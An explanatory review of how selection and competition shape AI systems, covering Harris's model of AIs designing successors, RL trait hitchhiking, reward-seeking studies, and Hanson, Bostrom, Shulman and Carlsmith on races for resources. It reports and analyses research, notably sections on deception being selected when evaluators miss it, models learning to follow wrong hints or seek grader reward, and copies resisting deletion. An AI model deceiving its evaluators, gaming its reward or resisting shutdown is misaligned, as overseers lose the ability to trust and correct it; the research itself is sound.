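The technologist Perry Metzger once predicted that selection pressure would persist wherever competitors for limited resources can pass on their characteristics. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that the important question is how much pressure there would be. Yudkowsky used the Price equation to argue that selection builds complex adaptations when seven conditions hold:

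- entities replicate;
- their characteristics vary substantially;
- their rates of reproduction vary substantially;
- the characteristics and the rates stay correlated;
- offspring inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations;
- births often renew a significant part of the population;
- all of this continues for many rounds.

Companies compete, fail and occasionally spin off new companies, but a spin-off cannot copy its parent's leaders, who shape much of a company's character. If companies no longer resemble their ancestors after four generations, at most four generations of selection can accumulate. In DNA, only about one letter in 100 million changes per generation. This gives a gene with a 3 per cent advantage time to spread, which takes 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example, before a gene that depends on it arises.

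Bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, much as burning out removes short-lived stars from the night sky, but new stars do not inherit the survivors' longevity. Yudkowsky compares the contributions of selection and design in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A complex feature may take hundreds of bits to specify, and people supply them by designing it. Bankruptcy adds only a few, since picking one company out of a hundred takes about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100).

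Biologists are still working out how efficiently selection gains information. In the 1960s Motoo Kimura linked the information gained to lost fitness, since a lineage that is still adapting has lower mean fitness than one that has already adapted. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) found that Kimura's model did not fit experiments with the bacterium *E. coli*. They recovered the basic relationship using computational learning theory, and showed that in the long run selection is an optimal procedure for the basic problem an evolving population faces. But even an optimal procedure needs rounds of copying to learn, while a designer who already knows what works can skip both the rounds and the lost fitness, so the result does not undermine Yudkowsky's argument about companies.

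Yudkowsky's other case is the nanodevice, a hypothetical molecule-sized machine that copies itself. Such devices could copy their instructions accurately for thousands of generations. But the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, has proposed encrypting the instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles all of them. An error would then produce a useless device instead of a slightly different one.

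Errors in assembly could still spread if a faulty robot arm built equally faulty arms. Yudkowsky expects the benefits to be tiny, such as a device that copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. Even if the fault correlated perfectly with faster copying, the covariance would be tiny because it also depends on the size of the difference. The devices would also run out of material after a few generations.

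AI systems partly resemble each of these cases. Copies of a model's weights are like the encrypted nanodevices, because copying a file introduces almost no errors that later copies could inherit. Successive models are more like companies, because designers supply most of the complexity and there have been few generations. Competition alone is therefore unlikely to give AI systems an elaborate survival instinct soon, though designers or training might.

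Two comments beneath the essay weaken the comparison. One commenter observed that companies copy one another's successful ideas without anything like biological reproduction. An idea can outlast the company that first had it, and AI developers imitate one another in the same way. A second commenter worried less about nanodevices' hardware than about their software, which could copy itself quickly and accurately wherever the devices could communicate.

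### How fast sorting works

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that the conditions may be necessary for complex structures, but objected that important changes need not involve such structures. The commenter gave the example of nanodevices that replicate until a separate circuit stops them. A mutant without a working circuit would keep multiplying, and one step of selection would be enough for a disaster. The commenter also mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's hypothetical space colonists, who use up resources as they expand. A type that was very rare at the start could come to dominate the frontier without becoming much more complex.

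The objection is sound, and it is supported by the parasites in Tierra and in the RNA droplets, which arose by losing parts. Likewise, an AI agent without a spending limit would not need cumulative adaptation to spread. But an intricate strategy for avoiding detection would require either many rounds of selection or a capable designer.

How long sorting takes depends on the size of the advantage. When a variant goes from 1 to 99 per cent of a population, its ratio to the rest rises from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. If its relative advantage is s, the number of rounds is

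t = ln 9801 / ln(1 + s)

This gives about 311 rounds for a 3 per cent advantage and about 13 for a twofold one. If each round is a month, after which customers reconsider which agent to use, the 3 per cent advantage takes about 26 years and the twofold one just over a year. If agents start new copies themselves, a round might take ten minutes, and 311 rounds would take just over two days.

The formula is reliable only once a variant is fairly common. By Yudkowsky's figures, a new mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, because most new mutations die out by chance while they are rare. A company can avoid this rare stage by releasing a new model to millions of users at once.

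### AIs that design their successors

In Yudkowsky's examples, people are the designers and evolution is the slow alternative. Harris considers AIs that design the next generation of AIs and are themselves products of selection among earlier designs. Harris notes that AIs already play a substantial and growing part in this design work.

Harris starts from the standard biological model, which has a fixed set of genotypes, each with its own rate of reproduction. Mutation moves some offspring from one genotype to another and can move their descendants back, so the population settles into a balance between selection and mutation. A genotype whose mutants also do well can outcompete a fitter one that keeps losing offspring to small but ruinous mutations. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, known as survival of the flattest.

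Harris replaces this set of genotypes with an infinite tree of programs. Each program suggests possible successors, and no branch leads back to an earlier program. The number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits, so a lineage has almost no chance of designing the same program twice.

People and programs control different parts of the process. The program determines which successors it suggests, and people cannot change that. But people own the computers and decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, which is the program's fitness. They might base the decision on scores in objective tasks, or on their impressions after talking to the AIs and trying out their successors. If yₘ is the amount of program m, then the amount of program n in the next round is

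yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where fₘ is the fitness of program m and Qₙₘ is the probability that program m designs program n.

A program's long-run success depends on its descendants' fitness as well as its own. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one round, A's lineage leads by 3 to 2. After two rounds, B's lineage leads by 4 to 3, and after ten rounds it leads by 1,024 to 3.

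Harris measures this long-run growth with the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the total size of a program's lineage after s rounds, the exponent is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A lineage's exponent is the geometric mean of the factors by which it multiplies each round. It is 1 for program A and 2 for program B. If one part of the population has a lower exponent than all the rest, its share shrinks towards zero. A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's.

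Fast copiers therefore win in this model only if their successors also copy quickly or go on to design programs that do. The owner of the computers may have trouble telling in time which program is better, since A looks better when the owner has to choose.

### When fitness rises and when it does not

Nothing in the model so far makes fitness rise. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one successor, which is less fit, and fitness declines towards zero. There is only one program at any time, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole decline. Harris concedes that it seems odd for an AI to design a less intelligent successor, but notes that a temporary loss of fitness could be necessary for long-term success.

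Two further assumptions guarantee improvement. The first is that fitness has an upper limit f*, the highest value that programs in the tree can reach or approach. The second is that every program has at least a probability η of leaving a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only exact copies. Harris proves that mean fitness then converges to f*, and that almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

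An example with numbers shows how the proof works. Let f* be 10 and η be 0.2, and consider the locked copies with a fitness above 9. They multiply more than ninefold each round. Everything else in the population grows more slowly:

- Programs with a fitness of 9 or less multiply at most ninefold.
- Unlocked programs with a fitness above 9 can multiply up to tenfold, but at least a fifth of their offspring are locked copies. They add at most eight programs each to the rest of the population.

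The locked copies with fitness above 9 therefore take over. The same reasoning works for 9.9 or any other threshold below 10, so mean fitness must approach 10.

Exact copying matters here. Harris also considers a weaker assumption, that every program has at least a probability η of designing some successor as fit as itself, though not necessarily a locked one. Mean fitness can then rise and fall forever. Its long-run geometric mean cannot fall below η times f*, which is only 2 out of a possible 10 with the numbers above.

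The upper limit also matters. Without it, each new program could be so much fitter than the last that its offspring far outnumber all the older locked copies, even if most of those offspring are failures. A large share of the population could then repeatedly have very low fitness, even as mean fitness kept reaching new highs.

Developers can imitate locking by keeping old weights and continuing to run them. The program stays exactly the same, but its fitness can change if people start to want different things from AI systems. In Harris's model a program's fitness never changes, so the guarantee applies better to fixed criteria than to a market where customers' demands shift.

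### Selecting for capability and deception together

High fitness benefits people only if fit programs are also useful. Harris shows that if a program's expected usefulness is bounded and depends smoothly on its fitness, then expected usefulness converges to its value at maximum fitness. The bound is needed because if a single very unfit program could do unlimited harm, the expected outcome could be disastrous even as such programs became vanishingly rare.

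Harris then considers AIs that gain computing power in two ways, by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them:

f = f_C + f_D

In this model, fitness is the sum of f_C, which comes from real capability, and f_D, which comes from deception. An AI can have any amount of either, and successors inherit the two independently. If fitness has an upper limit and programs leave locked copies, the population reaches the maximum of both, because mean fitness approaches the largest possible sum and could not do so if either part stayed below its maximum.

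Even a small reward for deception is enough for deceptive AIs to dominate the population. If the most capable design earns 2 copies per round and successful manipulation adds 0.2, a deceptive AI has a 10 per cent advantage over an equally capable honest one. Deceptive AIs then go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 96 rounds. This can happen without anyone wanting deception, and the evaluators may be satisfied throughout because capability is also rising.

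The result holds only if deception increases an AI's number of copies on average. If a deceptive AI gains 0.2 copies when evaluators miss the deception and loses 1 when they catch it, the gains and losses cancel out when evaluators catch one deception in six. Selection favours the honest AI above that rate. Boudry's expectation that companies will eliminate deceptive models therefore depends on how often they catch deception and how severely they respond.

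However, some forms of deception are harder to catch than others, and the population in Harris's model moves towards whichever is most advantageous. Evaluators would therefore have to catch more than one in six cases of the form they are worst at detecting.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. AIs could exploit flaws in those tests too, but they would gain no particular advantage from deceiving people. The suggestion suits tasks with checkable answers, such as computation. It is harder to apply to honest advice, because an automatic test would need a way to identify which advice was honest.

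### What Harris leaves out

Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond strategically to other lineages. AIs and people do not adjust to each other's behavior. A program cannot take the current population into account when it designs a successor.

The tree also rules out recombination, so no program can merge code from two lineages or reuse part of an earlier system. Developers routinely do both, as Drexler stresses, so an improvement from one lineage can save a failing one. With recombination, lineage exponents would predict less, because a program's success would no longer depend only on its own descendants.

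In the RNA droplets, each molecule's growth depended on which other molecules shared its droplet. Programs in Harris's model do not interact, and each program's fitness depends only on the program itself. A parasite therefore cannot live off other programs or preserve diversity by holding back the leading program so that its rivals survive. The model addresses whether fast copiers win, but because its assumptions rule out these interactions, it provides no evidence that AI agents would lack parasites or diversity.

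### Selection inside training

Selection also happens while a single model is trained. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The forum post *Price's equation for neural networks* drew a parallel between training and the Price equation. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the full equation for reinforcement learning. They treat the possible answers as the population, and the factor by which a training step changes an answer's probability as that answer's relative fitness.

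The transmission term is zero for traits visible in the answer itself. A flattering answer remains flattering whichever version of the model gives it, so the trait can become more common only if training raises the probability of flattering answers. Training does this whenever those answers tend to score well, even if flattery itself doesn't affect the score, an effect Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

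The researchers tested the idea on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and it earned a reward only for correct answers. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. They trained three models under each condition and measured how much incorrect hints changed the models' answers.

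Incorrect hints had almost no effect by the end of training on models whose hints had been right at most a quarter of the time. But when hints were right 50 per cent of the time, one of the three models ended up following almost every incorrect hint, as did two of the three at 75 per cent and two of the three at 90 per cent. The arithmetic was not too hard, since a model trained without hints learned to answer 99 per cent of the questions correctly, but following the hint was another way to earn the reward.

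The sum of the selection terms differed from the measured change by less than 0.016. The equation is true by definition, so this close match mainly shows that the researchers could estimate its terms from samples. They acknowledge that the equation accounts for changes between two versions of a model but does not forecast them. Differences between models trained in the same way also suggest that chance plays a large part.

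Even so, the experiment supports part of Ellen's claim that selection acts on effects that nobody tracks. Selection did so here under a single developer who had complete control and a correct reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest penalizing unwanted traits in the reward, which requires the developer to have thought of each trait and found a way to measure it.

A trait's covariance with reward does not fully determine how fast training changes it. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives a relation that mirrors an equation from the genetics of breeding, Russell Lande's

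Δz̄ = Gβ

where β is the strength of selection on each trait and G describes the heritable variation available. In a neural network, the counterpart of G describes how readily training can move the model's behaviour in each direction. Two habits with the same covariance with reward can therefore spread at different speeds. The relation holds at the very start of training, under idealised conditions.

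Safety researchers worry about reward-seeking, in which a model pursues whatever its grader will score highly instead of the task its developers intended. In July 2026 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can strengthen this trait. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect.

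*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for explaining why traits spread during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and so test arguments that they have so far made mostly in words.

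The forum post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simplified calculation shows why diversity could have this effect. Suppose training lasts 100 rounds and each success multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task grows by the same factor as a general habit of seeking reward, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the rounds are split equally among ten kinds of task, each trick succeeds in 10 rounds and the general habit succeeds in all 100. The habit's weight relative to each trick then rises more than 5,000-fold, so it overtakes them even if it started with a thousandth of their weight.

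In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training must be for it to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. If this hypothesis is right, the results for o3 and Olmo 3 need not conflict, since the two models may have differed in training diversity or in how common reward-seeking was before training. Training copies of one model on different numbers of tasks, with the same total compute, would separate these explanations.

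## Theory of competition among agents that plan ahead

Unlike the programs in Harris's model, reasoning agents can watch their rivals and save resources for later. A slow copier that foresaw its own displacement might change its behavior in time to prevent this, or agree with its rivals to slow down together. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have argued about whether the fastest copier would still win in a population with such foresight. Many of their examples involve space colonies or digital copies of human minds, because copying could continue there for a very long time with nobody in charge.

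### A race for unclaimed resources

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models colonists who spread from one star system to the next. A colony lands, grows and then launches "seeds" towards other systems. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. Colonists have different values and are free to act on them, and the expansion has lasted long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

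The average number of seeds that a colony delivers to the next region is

G = R / (C · A)

where R is the resources available for seeds at launch, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. If the next region is a distance x away and a generation takes time T, the lineage advances at speed x/T. The lineages at the front are those with the highest speed that they can sustain without dying out, which means the largest x/T for which G is at least 1.

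Suppose one in 100 seeds survives. A colony that waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds founds ten new colonies. A rival that launches as soon as it has 100 seeds founds only one, but does so earlier. The rival's lineage doesn't grow in number, but it gets further ahead with every generation. At a stable front, therefore, only one seed from each colony survives on average, and the colonists have given up the rest of their growth to move faster.

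Hanson's colonists choose when to launch and how fast and far to fly, and they anticipate what other colonies will do. Planning ahead does not slow the race, because selection acts on what the colonists want. Those who would rather stay and build a lasting civilisation never reach the front. Those who fall behind the front hurry to catch up if they keep their ancestors' preferences. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Slower colonists might later live on what the first wave left, which would preserve some diversity without any parasites. Hanson does not analyse these later waves closely.

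The result depends on the absence of property rights, which Hanson assumes because seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light would be hard to police. But AI agents run on chips that already have owners, so the model fits them better where ownership is weak, as with hacked computers, or where resources are still unclaimed. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

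### Why Bostrom thinks only a single power could stop it

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion for a case without a frontier. He considers uploads, which are human minds running on computers. People today have fewer children than they could, partly because evolution gave them a desire for sex and for raising children but no great desire for reproductive success itself. Pregnancy and childhood also take years. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would need no time to mature. If some of them wanted many copies, their population could grow faster than the economy until average income fell close to subsistence.

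Uploads that spent time or computing power on anything unproductive would then be at a disadvantage. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they buy specialised modules to handle arithmetic, language and finally decisions about their own lives, until no conscious being is left. In another, they remain conscious but do only repetitive work. Bostrom argues that we have no strong reason to rule out either outcome, since humour, play and perhaps consciousness may have been useful only under past conditions. He does not predict that either will happen.

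Bostrom uses the word "eudaemonic" for agents that keep consciousness and interests of their own. Rivals might take these agents' resources and drive them extinct, or the agents might survive without declining in number while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

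Preventing ruthless variants from arising would not be enough. Error-correcting codes can stop accidental mutations, but learning and new combinations of modules can still produce unintended agents. The starting population also already contains ruthless variants, since some people would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. The remaining option is to change which agents are fittest, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds.

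A free market might not ensure the survival of eudaemonic life by itself, even if most agents wanted it. Strong agents might steal from weak ones or get laws changed in their favour. Values might drift over many generations. Each agent might also leave others to pay for that survival, since its own contribution would make almost no difference.

A single country could introduce the tax, but this would slow its growth, and countries without the tax would overtake it. Selection would then act on states instead of individuals. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution, meaning a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that enforces itself.

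In this argument, foresight makes matters worse, because a country that expects to lose because of its eudaemonic policies may abandon them before any rival has overtaken it. Selection took 74 transfers to reshape RNA molecules, whereas planners can adopt the changes they expect selection to favor without waiting for it to act.

### Compete now, spend later

Hanson's and Bostrom's arguments both assume that agents with other interests keep spending resources on them during the race. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, replied in 2012 that such agents might wait instead. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that expand at the same time. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, while the other, the Locusts, wants only to expand. The first can behave almost exactly like the Locusts until it reaches the last accessible galaxy, then turn its share into happy lives.

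Its probes would need one extra instruction. Shulman estimated that this might slow them by a trillionth, so that when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the others would be a hundredth of a light year behind. The expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies probes can ever reach, so the race would end while the lag was still negligible. In an endless universe, even that lag would eventually decide the race. Hanson agreed that this could work, but noted that it requires a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human that patient.

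In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano generalised the point, with reasoning like that of the instrumental convergence argument. If agents gather resources whatever their long-term goals, those goals make little difference to which agents succeed, and natural selection mainly favours patience. Animals are different because they do not work backwards from distant goals, so they had to evolve drives that lead directly to reproduction. Human parents also cannot reliably copy their values into their children. Machines might overcome both limits.

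Simple arithmetic shows how much waiting is worth. Suppose two agents can double their resources each round, but one first spends a fraction d on something that brings no growth. After n rounds it has

(1 − d)ⁿ

times as much as its rival. If d is 1 per cent, the agent has 37 per cent of its rival's resources after 100 doublings. If d is 10 per cent, it has about 0.003 per cent.

The 1 per cent agent's total spending along the way is only about 1 per cent of what it holds at the end, because most growth comes in the last few rounds. If it had waited, it could have spent almost three times as much in total. The blog post *On Evolved Values* similarly argues that people who are content to pursue their present values have to accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining share of future behaviour.

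A hundred doublings is an extreme case, since it multiplies resources by about 10³⁰. Ten doublings still multiplies them more than a thousandfold, and after ten the agent that spends 1 per cent has 90 per cent of its rival's resources, while the one that spends 10 per cent has 35 per cent. Small indulgences therefore leave an agent only slightly behind if the competition ends fairly soon, but large ones leave it far behind even then.

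### What markets select for

Economists have proved a version of the claim about patience. In their models, traders compete for wealth instead of making copies, and a trader survives if it still has wealth in the long run. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper most, and those who do not eventually lose their wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any allocation in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In these economies, only patience and beliefs determine whether a trader survives.

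Economists measure patience with a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which is how much a trader values a benefit next round compared with the same benefit now. In the simplest case, where the same kind of event recurs with fixed probabilities, trader i's survival index is

sᵢ = ln βᵢ − Dᵢ,  with Dᵢ = Σ p · ln(p / pᵢ)

Here p is the true probability of each outcome and pᵢ is the probability that the trader assigns to it. The sum over the possible outcomes is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Traders with a lower index than some rival eventually lose everything.

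The index comes from comparing what a little extra consumption is worth to two traders, i and j. In an efficient allocation, the ratio of these marginal values after t rounds is

u′ᵢ / u′ⱼ = K · (βⱼ / βᵢ)ᵗ · (Pⱼ / Pᵢ)

where K is a constant and P is the probability that each trader had assigned to everything that has happened so far. If i is less patient or predicts worse, and the other trader has no offsetting weakness, the right-hand side grows without limit. Extra consumption can become that valuable to i only if i has almost nothing left.

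Two traders, Ann and Bob, bet on a fair coin. Ann knows the coin is fair, and her discount factor is 0.95. Bob thinks heads comes up 60 per cent of the time, but he is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98. Ann's index is −0.051 and Bob's is −0.041, so Bob ends up with all the wealth despite being wrong about the coin. If Ann were as patient as Bob, her index would be −0.020 and she would end up with all the wealth instead.

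The index does not include what the traders enjoy doing with their wealth or, as Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection*, their attitude to risk. This supports Christiano's claim that competition selects for patience and otherwise does not favour some goals over others, but only under favourable conditions. The traders live forever, and total resources stay within fixed limits. Markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible outcome. The theorem also assumes that traders pay what they owe and do not rob one another.

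The result can fail when markets are incomplete. Preferences other than patience can then affect survival, and more accurate beliefs may not help. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. The rational traders respond by saving less and consuming more now, which is the best choice for them, but the optimists save more and end up with the wealth.

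Competition among companies can work against the owners they are supposed to serve. *Market Competition and Selection* describes a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such firms keep only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts them. Firms that keep more of their earnings are more likely to survive, so the survivors are the firms that put off paying their owners, much as the winners of Shulman's race put off producing happiness.

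The theorems concern sorting, since the market only redistributes wealth among traders present at the start. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, warn against reading the models as biology, because they contain nothing like genetic transmission. The models also leave out learning from other people.

This kind of sorting tends to reduce diversity. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* notes that a crowd can predict better than any of its members if their errors cancel out, but that standard models eventually select the most accurate individual and so lose this benefit. Foresight alone does not preserve diversity in these models. The paper lets some traders' beliefs depend partly on the market consensus, and finds conditions under which different beliefs persist and the crowd keeps its advantage.

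### Races that everyone loses

People can plan, yet fishing fleets exhaust stocks their crews know would recover if fished less, and governments build arsenals they would rather not pay for. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates such races, which leave every participant worse off, from competition in which some values have a built-in disadvantage, and the two problems need different remedies.

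Suppose two fleets share 100 tonnes of fish. If both wait a year, the stock grows to 150 tonnes and each takes 75. If only one fleet fishes now, it gets all 100 and the other gets nothing. If both fish now, they get 50 each. Fishing now is better for each fleet whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of 75. More patience does not help, because a patient fleet can take the fish now and invest the proceeds. The threat of retaliation next year is also weak, because there will be no fish left.

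Both fleets would gain from an agreement to wait, but each would also gain from breaking it. An inspector could deter cheating with a fine equivalent to 100 tonnes. If a fleet trusts the other to wait, cheating gains it 25 tonnes, so the inspector would have to catch more than one cheat in four. If it expects the other to cheat, waiting costs it 50 tonnes, so the inspector would have to catch more than half. Without an inspector, the fleets could foresee all of this and still overfish.

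Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because everyone prefers the agreement and better technology may make promises more credible. Bostrom suggests advanced agents might prove their commitments by letting others inspect their minds, or by changing their own motivations so they could not later switch sides. In a war between coalitions, some eudaemonic agents might then secure permanent protection by joining the winners early. Bostrom regards this as a costly and risky route to a de facto singleton.

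The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes agents that commit to cooperate only if the other side has made the same commitment. Programs could check this by reading each other's code. But the center warns that credible commitments might also make conflict worse. If two AIs each commit to accepting at least 60 per cent of a resource, neither can back down, and they may destroy the resource by fighting over it. Commitments help only if they are compatible, so agents need some way to coordinate before they commit.

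### Values that cannot wait

Carlsmith's other problem would remain even if agreements were perfectly enforced. The reply that agents can postpone pursuing their values assumes that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals, which Christiano later called the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith describes several ways this could fail. An agent with good values may refuse to lie or steal while its rivals do both. It may need to protect fragile humans, or want to reflect carefully before acting while others rush ahead. The most competitive strategy may also involve suffering or tyranny that the agent wants to prevent.

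An agent cannot postpone acting on any of these values until the race is over, because if it exploits people for a hundred rounds and then stops, it has still exploited them. How far such a value sets an agent back depends on whether the resources it takes grow with the agent. An agent that loses 1 per cent of its resources to honesty in every round falls to 37 per cent of its rival's size after 100 doublings, as before. Protecting a fixed number of people sets an agent back much less. If it starts with 100 units and uses one unit per round to keep those people safe, it still has 98 per cent of its rival's resources after any number of doublings, because one unit soon becomes a trivial share of its total.

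This assumes that rivals do not exploit the agent's commitment to protect people. If they can threaten those people, the agent may have to concede far more than protection normally requires.

Carlsmith is most concerned about agents like Shulman's Locusts, which value expansion for its own sake. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would let a probe reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something else would usually refuse, and two such agents could agree not to burn it. The Locusts would burn it and see no benefit in agreeing not to. Shulman's estimate of a trillionth covers only the weight of an extra instruction, not this difference. Patient agents could also burn resources early on, when a small gain in speed might secure many more galaxies, but they would stop once they were losing more than they gained.

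How much the Locusts would win depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier in space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80 per cent, and so estimated that leaving the Locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is less confident about the physics. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how agents with other values could lose a good deal without disappearing.

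Patient agents might also change while they wait. An agent that spends a hundred rounds gathering resources may come to value the gathering itself, and Carlsmith suspects that competition would favour agents that did. Shulman replies that computers can correct copying errors, but error correction does not stop agents from changing as they learn or design their own successors.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, at least to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing powerful. Limits this strong come close to Bostrom's singleton, and Carlsmith stresses the dangers. A power strong enough to prevent every unwanted competitor could become a tyranny, or it could end experimentation and leave the world stuck with its mistakes. A badly run singleton might be worse than the competition it replaced.

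### What a patient population would look like

Foresight changes which values can last. Under blind selection, any goal other than copying itself puts a replicator at a disadvantage, whereas an agent that plans ahead can keep such a goal if it can postpone acting on it or satisfy it with few resources. This holds for harmful goals as well as kind ones, since an AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with paper clips could wait as patiently as one that wanted to make people happy.

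The pressure towards growth remains, because agents that postpone their other goals grow as fast as possible in the meantime. A patient altruist and a Locust would behave almost identically during the race, so their restraint or expansion would be weak evidence of what either would do afterwards. The altruist could slow down safely only if limits on growth were enforceable, even against agents that reject them.

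For AI agents that companies run today, the patience that matters is mostly the owners'. An agent that its owner can switch off has no resources of its own to save, and cannot count on being there to spend any savings. The owner decides whether to spend revenue on more chips, on safety or on dividends, and so must weigh growth against other uses of the money. A safety measure that takes 1 per cent of a company's resources in each doubling would leave it only slightly behind a rival without the measure after ten doublings. One that takes 10 per cent would leave it with about a third of the rival's resources, unless customers paid enough to make up the difference or a regulator imposed the same burden on both.

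## Theory of cooperation and shared weakness among identical copies

Fishing fleets and space colonists race for resources because each wants them for itself. Exact copies of an AI agent may have less reason to compete, since they may all have the same goal, but they share the same weaknesses. Biologists have studied both effects in clones, and game theorists have studied how programs could cooperate if they could read one another's code.

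### Hamilton's rule for clones

Hendrycks's claim that AIs will favour one another rests on Hamilton's rule, the kin-selection condition r · b > c that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Relatedness (r) is 1 between clones, so even fatal self-sacrifice can spread if the recipients gain more copies (b) than the helper loses (c).

Animal bodies depend on cooperation among related cells. Most of an animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg and will leave no descendants after the animal dies. They support the egg or sperm cells, which carry the same genes. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) notes that complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell have evolved only in groups that grew by cell division. Groups formed by separate cells crawling together have not become as complex. In one slime mould, the cells in a group have an average relatedness of 0.98, yet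 some lineages still cheat by becoming spores more often and leaving others to die as the stalk.

The rule applies to simple replicators too. In *Kin Selection in the RNA World*, cooperation evolves more readily when RNA molecules mostly meet identical molecules. What matters is how similar the two parties are compared with the rest of the population, which *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* writes as

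R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Here Q is the probability that helper and recipient carry the same version of the trait, and Q̄ is the probability that two random members of the population do.

Suppose half the agents in a market run a model that helps others and half run a model that does not, so Q̄ is 0.5. If agents deal only with their own copies, Q and R are both 1. If they deal with other agents at random, Q is 0.5 and R is zero. The helpful model then helps its rival as often as itself, so its sacrifices gain it nothing. Being a copy therefore matters only if copies meet more often than they would by chance, or can recognise one another.

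If every agent in the population is identical, the formula gives 0/0. Selection has no variants to act on, so it cannot make such a population more cooperative. Any cooperation among the copies has to come from their training or instructions. A model that learned to beat every opponent may also try to beat its own copies.

### Copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers how far cooperation could go among copied emulations, which Bostrom calls uploads. A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

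Much of the advantage comes from deletion. A human worker gets tired, bored and distracted, but an emulation's owner could save its state at its most productive moment, start a new copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. If a worker's average output is half its peak, this doubles what the same computer produces. Shulman also imagines teaching thousands of copies in different ways, keeping the best and deleting the rest. Members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted, whereas emulations that feared deletion would resist.

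In an unregulated market, copying would push wages down to subsistence, as in Bostrom's scenario. A lineage that got twice as much work from each computer could then outbid the other lineages, which could no longer afford to run. A country that banned the practice would fall behind, as would one that adopted Bostrom's tax.

Such a lineage might still copy itself less than it could. If someone develops a better worker and its copies multiply without limit, wages collapse and the developer earns little from the improvement. Companies use patents and copyright to prevent this. Copies with a shared goal could instead keep their numbers low enough to stay profitable and spend the profits on further research. RNA molecules cannot do this, which qualifies the finding that fast copiers win, because the lineage that ends up with the most resources may be one whose members pass up chances to copy themselves.

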